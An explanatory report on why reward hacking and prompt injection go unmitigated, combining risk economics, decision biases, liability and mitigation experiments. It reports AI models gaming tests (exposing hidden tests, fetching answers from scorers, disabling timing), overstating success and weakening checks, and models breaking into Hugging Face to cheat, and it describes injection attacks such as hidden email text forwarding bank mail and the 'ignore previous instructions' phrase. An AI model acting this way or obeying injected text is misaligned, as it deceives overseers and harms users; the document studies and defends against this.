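# Why well-documented AI failures can go unmitigated in deployment

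## What it means to leave a known AI failure unmitigated

Some failures of artificial intelligence (AI) systems recur often enough that researchers have named and described them. Engineers call these failure modes. Some failure modes have been public knowledge for years, yet developers (the organisations that train AI models or build products on them) still release products that have them. Deployers (the organisations that use these products in their own work) still buy them. Two of the best-documented failure modes are reward hacking, which results from how developers train models and happens without any ill will, and prompt injection, which needs an attacker.

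### Reward hacking

A model hacks its reward when it scores well on the measure its developer uses to train or test it, without doing what the developer wanted. This happens because developers can rarely measure what they care about, so they use a stand-in. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) gives user ratings as the stand-in for helpful conversation and passing automated tests as the stand-in for working code. When the stand-in rewards something other than what the developer wants, training can strengthen the wrong behaviour.

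In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing video game called CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none directly for finishing it. The researchers assumed that a high score would reflect a well-run race. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each loop to hit them just after they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who described the case in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), thought it harmless and amusing in a game but warned that the same kind of mismatch could lead to dangerous actions elsewhere.

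Ten years later the same fault turns up in AI that writes software. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (June 2026), Jain reported on tests at Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools. The tests came from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) in which a model must repair real bugs from public software projects. People had already repaired those bugs, so the answers were on the web and sometimes in the project's own change history. Cursor had a second model read 731 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 Max. The second model judged that Opus had retrieved the known repair, instead of working one out, in 63 per cent of the successful attempts. When Cursor removed the change history and blocked most internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent.

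Whether looking up an answer counts as cheating depends on what the test is for. A human programmer who found an existing fix would be doing the job well, and Jain accepts that some tests should allow it. Here it is reward hacking because people read the score as a measure of how well the model can solve bugs itself. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found a clearer case: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had put code into its interim submissions that exposed a task's hidden tests. METR was estimating the length of tasks the model could complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

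Unlike the boat program, which had no concept of a race, current models can usually tell what the user wants. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a test in which researchers asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast piece of code. o3 wrote code that fetched the correct answer from the scoring program and disabled part of the timing. When the researchers then asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" every time.

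### Prompt injection

Suppose a small firm connects an AI assistant to its mailbox, and each morning an employee asks it to summarise the new mail and answer routine questions. One message looks like an ordinary invoice query, but the sender has added a line at the bottom, in white text on a white background, telling the assistant to forward the last ten messages from the firm's bank to an outside address. The assistant treats this line as an instruction and forwards the messages, while the employee sees only the summary.

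This is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in a model's input that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. The assistant in the example is an agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending email or running code, so an injected line can trigger harmful actions as well as spoil an answer. The example is invented, but it is close to current practice. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda has found fraudulent emails designed to manipulate both the reader and the reader's AI assistant.

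On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside publicly showed that GPT-3, an OpenAI model, would drop a translation task if the sentence to be translated contained an instruction to ignore its directions and write something else. The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the attack and compared it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep commands separate from data, and Willison hoped for something similar in language models. Four days later Willison (2022), in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, admitted that he did not know how to stop the attack reliably. By April 2023 he thought that separating instructions from data would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, with existing kinds of model.

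David C explains the reason in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A database distinguishes commands from data, but a language model receives both as a single run of text and predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from everything that came before. The developer's instructions and the stranger's email arrive in the same run, and nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between them. Developers can train a model to give some parts of the text priority, but the underlying technology still does not distinguish instructions from data.

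### Four stages and three causes

Four things have to happen before a known failure mode stops doing harm in a product:

1. Someone documents the failure.
2. The organisation responsible for the product knows of it.
3. A mitigation exists, meaning any measure that makes the failure less likely or less harmful, whether or not it removes the failure.
4. The organisation has that mitigation in use.

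A product can get stuck at any of these. David C writes that even experienced web developers often do not understand prompt injection, and that some courses on building AI systems leave it out. A developer who took such a course may ship a vulnerable assistant without knowing it, three years after Willison's post. The leading developers do know about the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model the company released in September, reports OpenAI's own results on prompt injection. On one outside benchmark, attackers with fifteen attempts at a scenario succeeded in an estimated 8.5 per cent of cases, against 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has mitigations in use and releases the model with the risk that remains after them, known as residual risk. "Unmitigated" is thus usually a matter of degree, so it is more useful to ask which available measures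 an organisation has left out, and why.

SQL injection shows that a mitigation can exist and still go largely unused. People first described the attack in the 1990s, and parameterised queries stop it completely. Yet David C recalls that when attacks peaked around 2010, few of the websites that relied on SQL had dealt with the risk. Jain's report contains a smaller example. The maintainers of SWE-bench had removed the revealing change history from their test environments, but Cursor was running copies it had taken before that fix. Jain doesn't say why, but quite possibly nobody had thought to replace them.

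A gap at the last stage can have three causes. The simplest is that no adequate fix exists. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be, and advises organisations that cannot tolerate the remaining risk to consider not using a language model for the job. Reward hacking may be a similar case. It annoys users and so costs developers money, which gives developers some reason to get rid of it. Since it persists in models from several developers, METR inferred that it may not be easy to solve. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because reward hacking could also persist if developers shared a blind spot or copied one another.

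A developer may also leave out a known fix because adding it would lose money. David C recommends a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, the assistant in the mailbox example could not forward the bank's messages after reading a stranger's email, because the stranger isn't allowed to forward them. It also could not do much of what the firm bought it for. Suppose, with invented figures, that building in the rule would cost the assistant's developer $2 million a year in lost sales, while successful attacks cost the developer $500,000 a year in refunds and support and cost its customers $5 million. The developer would be correct to calculate that it does better without the rule, even though the developer and its customers together would gain from it. Economists call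 the customers' loss an externality, a cost of a decision that falls on people other than the one who makes it.

If the only change were that attacks cost the developer itself $3 million a year, the rule would save the developer more than it costs. A developer that still left it out would be failing by its own standard, and only in this case does the word "bias" apply in the strict sense of a systematic error of judgement. Even then, the word needs care, because the people making a firm's decisions can have different interests from the firm. A product manager whose bonus depends on the launch date may have sound personal reasons to skip a measure that would save the company money.

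Each of these causes explains why a firm didn't take a particular measure, so a single failure mode can involve all of them. A firm with a vulnerable assistant may be unable to make the model immune. It may have decided against limiting the assistant's privileges because customers would leave. And it may have neglected, for no good reason, to log the assistant's actions, a modest step that David C also recommends. Outsiders see only that the assistant is vulnerable, so to tell the causes apart they need evidence about what each measure would have cost, who would have borne the losses, and what people in the firm believed when they decided.

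### The six biases

If some firms do leave out measures that would pay, research on natural disasters offers possible explanations. *The Ostrich Paradox* (2017), by Robert Meyer and Howard Kunreuther of the Wharton School, examines why people neglect protection against floods, storms and earthquakes. Meyer explained the title to Wharton Magazine by saying that ostriches, which cannot fly, survive by running. He thinks people should likewise plan around the limits of their own judgement, and the book proposes a "behavioural risk audit" for doing so. It traces most errors of preparation to six biases, which Meyer and Kunreuther find in communities and organisations as well as in individuals. Their own examples concern floods, and the AI versions in the last column below are hypotheses.

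| Bias | Definition | Example from floods | Possible AI form (hypothesis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopia | People weigh costs and benefits over too short a period | A homeowner rejects flood-proofing because of the upfront cost | A developer puts off redesigning an assistant's permissions because the work costs money this quarter |
| Amnesia | People forget the lessons of past disasters too soon | A household lets its flood policy lapse | A deployer restricts its assistant after an attack, then lifts the restrictions a few quiet months later |
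| Optimism | People underestimate the chance that they will suffer a loss | A resident thinks a flood unlikely and finds insurance overpriced | A deployer reads about attacks on other firms and assumes nobody will bother with its own assistant |
| Inertia | People who are unsure of the benefit keep to the status quo or the default | A resident keeps postponing the purchase of storm shutters | A team leaves the supplier's settings alone, with the assistant free to send mail unchecked |
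| Simplification | People attend to only some of the relevant facts | A buyer never learns the flood risk of the address | A deployer hears that a filter stops 99 attacks in 100 and does not ask how often an attacker can try |
| Herding | People copy what they see others do | A household goes uninsured because its neighbours do | A developer releases an agent with few safeguards because its competitors did |

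The filter in the simplification row shows how much one missing fact can matter. If each attack email independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who sends a hundred has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through.

Meyer told Wharton Magazine that excessive optimism is probably the most fundamental of the six. *Role of Heuristics and Biases in Decision-making for Low Probability Events* (Kunreuther and Meyer, 2020) describes two ways it can work. Someone may calculate carefully but use too low a probability, or they may dismiss the probability as too small to worry about and never consider the consequences. In a company, the first error would leave a record, perhaps a risk assessment with a doubtful number, but the second might leave none, which makes it much harder for a researcher to find.

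Most of the behavior these hypotheses describe can also be explained without bias. A start-up with six months of cash has little reason to spend it on preventing a breach three years away. A developer that matches its competitors' safeguards may be copying them without thought, or may have correctly concluded that stricter limits would lose it the market. To show bias, a study would need evidence that the firm stood to gain from acting differently.

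### Where the comparison with natural disasters weakens

Kunreuther and Meyer write about unlikely events with serious consequences, whereas reward hacking is mostly common and minor. METR found it in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on one large set of software tasks, and in every run of one task from another set. It described the behaviour as "relatively benign (if annoying)", because the resulting code usually failed in obvious ways and the model openly described what it was doing. The problem may be somewhat worse in ordinary use. Rogero cites an analysis of real coding sessions by the research organisation Transluce, which found agents overstating their success or weakening the checks on their work. Nearly 2 per cent of the sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case.

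A team that sees reward hacking every week can hardly think it unlikely, or forget it the way a household can forget a flood from twenty years ago. Amnesia and optimism therefore look like weak explanations for why everyday reward hacking goes unmitigated. Habituation seems more likely, since people who see a fault many times without serious harm may stop treating it as a fault. The comparison with floods fits extreme cases of reward hacking better. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to cheat on tests they had been set. A developer who judged reward hacking by its weekly annoyances would probably have thought such an event very unlikely.

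Prompt injection also departs from the model because, unlike a storm, it involves an adversary who studies defences and changes methods. David C warns against filters that block known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", since an attacker can reword the attack endlessly. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are now developing tools for prompt injection attacks on AI agents.

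This makes optimism harder to diagnose. Researchers can check a homeowner's estimate of flood risk against records, which give a reasonably stable figure. A deployer that has never suffered an injection may only have been too small to interest anyone, and cheap attack tools could change that within months. Its low estimate might have been right when it made the decision and badly wrong a year later. Attackers' adaptation also affects how much a mitigation is worth. A firm may have good reason not to pay for a filter that attackers will soon get round, but it has less reason to ignore fixed limits on what the assistant can do, which hold however the attacker words the email.

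## Theories of when neglecting a known hazard is rational and when it is a bias

A firm that leaves out a protective measure may have judged badly, or the measure may have cost more than it was worth. Economists distinguish the two cases with an expected-value test. The firm multiplies the measure's reduction in the yearly chance of a loss by the size of the loss to get the average saving per year. It discounts future savings at a yearly rate, because money in hand now could earn a return, then adds up the savings over the measure's lifetime and compares the total with the measure's cost.

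Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm uses an AI assistant to read and answer its mail. Each year there is a 2 per cent chance that a prompt injection attack succeeds and costs the firm $2 million. For a single payment of $60,000, the firm can add a control that halves this chance for five years. In an average year the control saves 1 per cent of $2 million, or $20,000. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, with each saving arriving at the end of its year, the control is worth:

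$20,000 × (1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + 1/1.1³ + 1/1.1⁴ + 1/1.1⁵) ≈ $75,800

The firm should buy it, since doing so leaves the firm about $15,800 ahead. Each change in the table below alters one part of the calculation and is enough to make the firm decline to buy.

| Change to the sum | Value the firm puts on the control | Why the firm declines |
|---|---|---|
| None | $75,800 | It buys the control |
| Managers count only the first year's saving | $18,200 | Myopia |
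| Managers believe the yearly chance of a successful attack is 0.5 per cent | $19,000 | Optimism |
| Managers treat a 2 per cent chance as zero | $0 | Simplification |
| The firm will retire the assistant after three years | $49,700 | Short product life |
| The firm's investors demand a 20 per cent return | $59,800 | Expensive capital |
| Attackers learn to defeat the control after two years | $34,700 | Short-lived protection |
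| The firm has only $500,000 to lose | $19,000 | Limited assets |

### Errors that lead a firm to decline

A myopic manager may estimate the risk correctly but consider only the first year, while an optimistic one considers all five years but underestimates the yearly risk. The harm from either mistake depends on the control's price. At $60,000, the control is barely worth buying, so the firm would reject it if it estimated the yearly chance at below about 1.6 per cent. At $10,000, both managers would still buy it. Errors of this size therefore can't explain why a firm omits a control that is nearly free, as logging an assistant's actions may be.

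People can neglect a known hazard because they treat a small chance as zero. *Making America More Resilient toward Natural Disasters* (Kunreuther, Michel-Kerjan and Pauly, 2013) describes an imaginary family who can flood-proof their house for $1,500. The chance of a severe flood is 1 in 100 a year and the work would reduce the damage by $40,000, so it saves an average of $400 a year and is well worth doing over the life of the house. The family declines because floods don't worry them, even when someone offers to show them the data. Kunreuther and colleagues explain that the risk is below the family's threshold level of concern, so they never weigh the costs against the benefits. The same paper cites a laboratory experiment in which many people bid nothing for insurance against unlikely losses.

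Kunreuther and Meyer treat this kind of dismissal as a form of optimism. It is also a form of simplification, because it leaves the size of the loss out of the decision. A board that ignores every risk below 2.5 per cent a year would ignore the 2 per cent chance of an attack whether the attack would cost $2 million or $2 billion.

### Good reasons to decline

The Bensons, the Andersons' hypothetical neighbours, have an identical house. They have looked at the data and do worry about floods, but they can't afford the $1,500 for flood-proofing, and each year they put the work off until the next. Kunreuther and colleagues call lack of money the simplest explanation for such neglect, though they suspect that the Bensons also focus too much on the upfront cost. Neither house has flood-proofing, so a passer-by could not tell which family had misjudged the risk.

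Firms can have more good reasons than families to decline protection. A start-up that pays 20 per cent for its capital loses slightly by buying the control. A firm loses more if it replaces its assistant, or attackers get round the control, before the savings have built up. The firm with only $500,000 is a less comfortable case. Bankruptcy caps its loss, so the control saves it only 1 per cent of $500,000 a year. Over several years that comes to $19,000, the same figure the optimist reached by mistake, and an investigator who knew only that figure could not tell which firm had made an error.

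In this last case the firm's creditors and victims bear the rest of the $2 million. More often, the outside losses come on top of the firm's own. Suppose the control costs $100,000 instead of $60,000. It is still worth only $75,800 to the firm, so declining it is rational for the firm. Suppose also that a successful attack costs customers and other outsiders a further $6 million. The control then prevents an average of $80,000 of losses a year, worth about $303,000 over five years. Society would be about $203,000 better off if the firm bought it.

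This is the same externality as in the mailbox example, and customers could in principle remove it. If they knew the risk, they would pay less for a vulnerable assistant, so the risk to them would reduce the firm's revenue. But this requires customers to understand the product, and it doesn't protect people who never bought it, such as a supplier whose bank details were in the stolen mail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that firms have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. If criminals use stolen mail for a fraud six months later, the victim may never learn which company's assistant leaked it.

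### When protection depends on another firm

So far the firm's risk has depended only on its own choices. In *Interdependent Security* (2002; published in the *Journal of Risk and Uncertainty* in 2003), Kunreuther and the economist Geoffrey Heal analyze risks that also depend on the choices of others. Their main case is airline baggage. An airline that screens every bag at its own check-in desks can still lose a plane to a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag that travelled from Malta through Frankfurt and London, where nobody inspected it.

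For an AI version, take two identical firms whose assistants send each other documents. The model needs four quantities:

- p is the yearly chance that an attack enters through a firm's own assistant and harms that firm, if the firm has no control.
- q is the yearly chance that an attack enters through one firm's assistant and harms the other firm, if the first has no control.
- L is the loss to a firm that suffers an attack.
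- c is the yearly cost of the control.

The control stops every attack that enters through the firm's own assistant, but not those that arrive in documents from the partner, which the assistant trusts. Kunreuther and Heal also assume that a second attack in the same year adds nothing to the damage from the first.

If the partner has the control, the firm faces only its own risk, so it should buy the control whenever the cost, c, is less than the expected loss without it, pL.

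If the partner has no control, the firm pays c + qL with the control, since documents from the partner can still bring in an attack. Without it, the firm loses pL + (1 − p)qL. The factor (1 − p) is there because an attack through the partner adds a loss only if the firm hasn't already suffered one. The firm should buy if the first total is smaller than the second, and subtracting qL from both sides gives:

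c < pL − pqL = p(1 − q)L

The control is worth less than before because, with probability q, the firm would have suffered the loss anyway.

Now let p be 0.1, q be 0.3 and L be $1 million. The control is worth $100,000 a year if the partner has one too, but only $70,000 if it doesn't. At a price of $85,000, the firm's average yearly costs are:

| | Partner has the control | Partner has no control |
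|---|---|---|
| Firm buys the control | $85,000 | $385,000 |
| Firm does without | $100,000 | $370,000 |

Each firm does $15,000 better by matching its partner's choice. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither firm gains by changing its choice alone. In one, both firms have the control, and in the other, neither does. The firms can remain stuck in the second, each losing $370,000 a year on average, when each could be paying $85,000.

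Each firm has worked out correctly that the control is a bad purchase until its partner buys one. An outsider could easily mistake this for herding, because both firms leave out a measure that would help them, each explains that the other hasn't adopted it either, and both change their minds together. Each needs good reason to think that the other will act, not better information about the risk, which the model assumes they have in full. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an industry association could provide this assurance by making the measure a condition of membership. A fine of slightly more than $15,000 on firms without the control would also lead both firms to buy it, and neither would then have to pay the fine.

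If the price is $150,000 instead, each firm would rather do without the control whatever its partner does, although both would be better off if both bought it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to buy would not be enough because each firm would gain by breaking it. Liability could solve the problem. Kunreuther and Heal calculate that a firm liable for the damage it passes on would buy the control at any price below (p + q)L, here $400,000. But they doubt that the law can easily hold firms liable in this way, because it is expensive to prove where a loss began. Investigators needed months of forensic work to trace the Lockerbie bag, for example.

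The incentive to act alone gets weaker as a network grows. Kunreuther and Heal show that the value of acting alone falls towards zero when the hazard is a computer virus, which can spread from one machine to all the others, unlike a bomb, which can explode only once. If p and q are both 0.1 and L is still $1 million, the control is worth $90,000 to a firm with one unprotected partner, about $39,000 to a firm with nine and about $600 to a firm with forty-nine. AI agents that read one another's output could form a network of this kind.

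How far the model applies to AI depends heavily on its assumption that a second attack adds no damage. This holds for an aeroplane but less well for stolen data, because two leaks can expose different customers. If every attack caused new damage worth L, the control would save the firm pL whatever its partner did, and there would be only one equilibrium. The model therefore fits best where the first breach does most of the harm, for instance by destroying customers' trust. Experiments on interdependent risks have examined whether real people reach the better equilibrium.

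### Competition and liability

Competitors can affect a firm's decision even if attacks cannot spread between them. Suppose that adding the original $60,000 control delays the assistant's release by a month, and that the firm loses $20,000 in profit as customers go elsewhere. This loss exceeds the $15,800 the firm would have gained from the control, so it does better without it. Society loses much less than $20,000 from the delay, because the firm's competitors gain most of the profit it loses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same pressure on developers, who risk losing market share to less cautious rivals when they delay a model for further testing.

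*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises several models of extreme versions of this problem, in which firms race to build very powerful AI. Armstrong and colleagues showed in 2016 how the value of finishing first can weaken the incentive to be safe. In a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms share the risk of a disaster. They keep racing if the risk is low and stop if it is high, and they find it harder to slow down together when they can hide what their systems can do. These models concern disasters that would hit every competitor. A leaked mailbox mainly hurts one firm and its customers, so the models support the general point about speed more than any particular claim about prompt injection.

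Competition can also increase spending on safety, since buyers may prefer the safer product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that provides a language model and several competing firms that build on it. Competition generally leads those firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider, however, may spend too little, because the price it receives doesn't reflect the full benefit to everyone else. Suppose that making a model more resistant to injection costs its developer $600,000 and saves twenty deployers $40,000 each, or $800,000 in all. If the developer can recover only half of that saving through higher prices, it won't do the work. Tsoy's analysis is a reason to look for underinvestment among model developers, but not to assume it among the firms that build on their models. Those firms could still spend less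 than outsiders need, because the amount that maximises the industry's profit can be lower still.

The law could make firms count outsiders' losses, but only if the firms expect to pay for them. In the earlier example, the control costs $100,000 and outsiders stand to lose $6 million. Buying the control makes sense for the firm if it expects to pay more than about 11 per cent of those losses. Where courts have decided few cases, one careful firm could expect to pay 5 per cent and decline the control, while another could expect to pay 20 per cent and buy it. Developers may also hope to blame the user. Tesla argued, in a case about a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system, that the driver should have stepped in, but the jury was not persuaded.

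Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that those who could do most to prevent AI harms currently have the weakest legal incentive to do so. Courts generally hold people responsible for harms they could reasonably have foreseen. Ordinary users cannot foresee much of what an AI system will do, because they expect a system that sounds human to reason like one. For example, researchers found that a program that seemed to recognise wolves was recognising the snow behind them, which no user would have guessed from its answers. The developers of closed systems have the access and computing power to find such faults, but little reason to look hard or to publish what they find. Rane mentions competitive secrecy as one cause. Fear of liability may be another, since an internal report of a fault could later help to prove that the developer knew about it.

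Rane proposes that courts presume AI behaviour to be unpredictable unless developers show otherwise with published tests and independent evaluations. Looking for faults would then reduce a developer's legal risk.

Rane goes too far in claiming that the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini publish no tests of how their systems can go wrong. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, gives success rates for prompt injection attacks. Rane's argument is also weaker for well-known faults than for unfamiliar ones, because after four years of public warnings a developer would struggle to convince a court that nobody could have foreseen an attack by email. Outsiders still can't easily foresee how often a particular product will fail, and the developer largely decides how thoroughly to test for this and how much to disclose.

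### Biases that researchers have proposed for AI developers

Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, apply about twenty biases to judgments about AI, including those of developers and policymakers. They chose biases that seemed relevant and dropped those with weaker evidence. Most of the evidence for the remaining biases comes from experiments on topics other than AI, and they collected no data on how developers make decisions.

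Several of the effects they suggest would distort the firm's calculation in ways that Meyer and Kunreuther's six biases do not quite capture. One is the ostrich effect, a tendency to avoid bad news, which might lead a team never to run the test that would have revealed the 2 per cent chance. Another is the bystander effect, which makes people less likely to act when others could act instead. A deployer might assume that the developer has dealt with prompt injection, while the developer assumes that deployers will restrict what their assistants can do.

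The illusion of control, an exaggerated sense of one's influence over events, could lead a team to believe that its assistant follows instructions more reliably than it does. Roy-Stang and Davies cite evidence that this illusion is stronger in stressful and competitive conditions, and they suggest that a race to release products could strengthen it among developers. If they are right, competition gives a firm a sound reason to skip a mitigation and also makes its staff less able to see why they might need it, and the two effects would be hard to separate.

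Psychologists have also found that software teams are prone to escalation of commitment, in which people put more effort into a failing approach because of what they have already spent on it. A team that has built its assistant around unrestricted access to the mailbox might keep adding filters when redesigning the permissions would work better.

Meyer thinks optimism is probably the most fundamental of the six biases, but Roy-Stang and Davies decline to draw general conclusions about it, because people vary a great deal and can be optimistic and pessimistic at once. They may differ because Kunreuther and Meyer write about people who live with a familiar hazard, while Roy-Stang and Davies write about advanced AI, on which views range from total support to total opposition.

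These explanations are still proposals, and Roy-Stang and Davies suggest ways to test them. To test for the illusion of control, they propose having people play a game alongside AI partners that obey 100, 90 or 80 per cent of instructions, then asking the players how much control they felt they had. They also call for field research inside the organisations that develop and oversee AI. A laboratory result would show that people can be subject to the illusion, but only evidence from a firm could show that the illusion, rather than the firm's incentives, determined what the firm did.

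### How to tell a bias from an incentive

One way to test for bias is to change how people see a risk without changing what they stand to gain or lose. Kunreuther and colleagues note that a flood with a 1 in 100 chance each year has a more than 1 in 5 chance of occurring within 25 years, and that property owners take the second figure far more seriously. Similarly, the firm's 2 per cent yearly chance of an attack amounts to nearly 10 per cent over five years. If the board already knew the yearly figure but buys the control only after hearing the five-year one, bias is the likely explanation, because the payoffs are the same. The start-up with $500,000 to lose would have no reason to change its mind. The test fails if the messenger alters the payoffs. For example, a board that hears the five-year figure from a regulator may expect fines.

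The opposite approach is to make the firm legally responsible for all of the outsiders' losses. The $100,000 control would then be worth $303,000 to the firm, and a firm that had declined it only because others bore the harm would now buy it. An optimist who put the yearly chance of harm at 0.5 per cent would value the control at $75,800 and still decline. A myopic manager would also decline, because he or she would count only the first year's saving of about $72,700. If a firm still refused after such a change, that would be good evidence of an error, unless the managers who decide have interests of their own.

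Researchers could also compare decisions within one firm. If the firm stops its assistant from touching the firm's own payroll but lets emails from strangers trigger the assistant to send messages from customers' accounts, it evidently understands the attack and guards against the losses it would bear itself. If it leaves its payroll open too, when a cheap restriction would protect it, the externality can't be the whole explanation. Researchers could make a similar comparison of how long a firm gives its investments to pay for themselves. A company that allows ten years for a new data centre but only one for a security measure is applying a stricter standard to safety, and expensive capital cannot explain the difference.

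We can distinguish herding from interdependence by looking at whom the firm follows. In Kunreuther and Heal's model, a firm has reason to follow only partners that can pass on an attack, and only when the control costs between $70,000 and $100,000. A firm that waits for its partner when the control costs $20,000 is making a mistake. A firm that copies others that are neither its partners nor its competitors may be herding, though it might reasonably think they know something about whether the control works.

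The timing of a decision to drop a control can help identify amnesia, in which people forget a danger. A firm that drops a control after three years without incidents, though attackers are as active as before, has probably treated the lack of incidents as evidence that the risk has fallen. Normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a departure from a safety standard because nothing bad has yet followed, can produce the same pattern. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need to know whether people had forgotten the danger or had come to regard it as acceptable.

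Most of these comparisons require a firm's internal records, ideally showing the probability, time horizon and expected loss that managers used. If managers recorded a yearly probability of 0.5 per cent when the firm's own tests implied 2 per cent, that would be strong evidence of optimism. The evidence would be stronger if they had nothing to gain personally from a low figure, since people sometimes write down convenient numbers they don't believe.

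## Technical tests of how far reward hacking and prompt injection can be reduced

The firm in the invented example knew what its control cost and that it would halve the chance of a successful attack. Real developers have to find such figures by experiment, and the results affect how we should judge developers who leave a failure unmitigated. They can't be blamed for leaving out a fix that doesn't exist, but if a cheap and effective one does exist, its absence from a product needs another explanation.

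### Why databases have a complete fix and language models do not

Parameterised queries stop SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately. Suppose a shop's website looks up customers by name. The site's program first sends the command with a blank in place of the name, and the database determines what the command will do. The program then sends the name, which the database can look up but cannot run, so nothing an attacker enters as a name can change the command.

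A language model has no equivalent of the blank. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score whether a CV meets the firm's requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The model must read the CV to score it, and every line it reads can change what it writes next. The developer can put marks around the CV and tell the model that everything between them is data, but the marks and the explanation are only more text. The developer also cannot train the model to ignore everything that sounds like an instruction, because if a colleague's email asks for the minutes by Friday, the user probably wants the assistant to take notice.

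David C concludes that developers should see a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy" rather than treat prompt injection as a kind of code injection. A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its special privileges. Programmers can correct the confusion in ordinary software, but David C thinks that with a language model they can only make it rarer and limit the damage. The argument rests on how current models work, so it doesn't rule out a future design with a real boundary between instructions and data. For now, it means developers should plan for an attacker gaining control of every tool the model can use.

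### Making the model harder to fool

OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra showed that a new model can resist injection much better than one from a few months earlier and still be vulnerable. But success rates are hard to compare between developers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests by Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. The company collected 85 sessions in which agents wrote code or acted as personal assistants. It replayed each session on the model under test from the point where an outsider could have planted text, and inserted an attack written by Shade, its own attacking agent. The report advises caution in comparing models because Shade had trained against Anthropic's Claude models, and because a session recorded with one model can make another behave oddly. A model might therefore score well because the attacks suited a different target.

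To make a model more resistant, developers commonly attack it themselves, keep the attacks that work and train the model to carry on with the user's task despite them. Because writing attacks by hand is slow, they often train a second model to write them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the expectation that a more successful attacking model supplies better training material, using two published attack generators, PISmith and RL-Hammer, and two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B.

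They trained each model on each generator's successful attacks in two ways. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for finishing the user's task without obeying the attacker. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy what it did on the same task without an attack. They then tested the models against three unfamiliar kinds of attack on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack worked best, and the share of 97 ordinary tasks that the agent completed without an attack.

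| Model and training method | Source of attacks | Number of attacks collected | Success of best attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | | | | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 27.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | PISmith | 7,132 | 47.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 15.0% | 49.5% |
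| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | PISmith | 7,132 | 12.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama-8B, before training | | | | 40.2% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | RL-Hammer | 1,671 | 25.0% | 29.9% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | PISmith | 1,783 | 27.5% | 25.8% |
| Llama-8B, fine-tuning | RL-Hammer | 1,671 | 15.0% | 15.5% |
| Llama-8B, fine-tuning | PISmith | 1,783 | 20.0% | 16.5% |

In three of the four comparisons, the agent trained on the larger collection of attacks was easier to hijack, but only one gap is wide. With reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B, the best attack succeeded on 19 of the 40 tasks after training on PISmith's attacks and on 11 after training on RL-Hammer's. The other gaps are one or two tasks, and the two Llama-8B collections are almost the same size. The results are good evidence that training on more attacks doesn't guarantee more protection, but weak evidence that it usually makes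 agents easier to hijack. They also don't suggest that training is worse than no training, since Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reports that simple attacks had already worked on all 40 tasks against the untrained Qwen3-4B.

He and colleagues think the larger collections repeated the same few tricks. Once a generator finds a trick that works, such as announcing that the user's task is already finished, it earns its reward by repeating the trick on new tasks. Both generators, which are meant to help prevent prompt injection, have checks to encourage variety. But these checks measure differences in wording, so a generator can satisfy them by rephrasing the same trick, which is a form of reward hacking.

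PIPETTE, the alternative that He and colleagues built, sorts attacks by technique and gives the attack generator extra reward for finding a new technique. It also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks almost never worked. Attackers who could revise their text over about 250 attempts still succeeded on up to 10 per cent of the 40 tasks.

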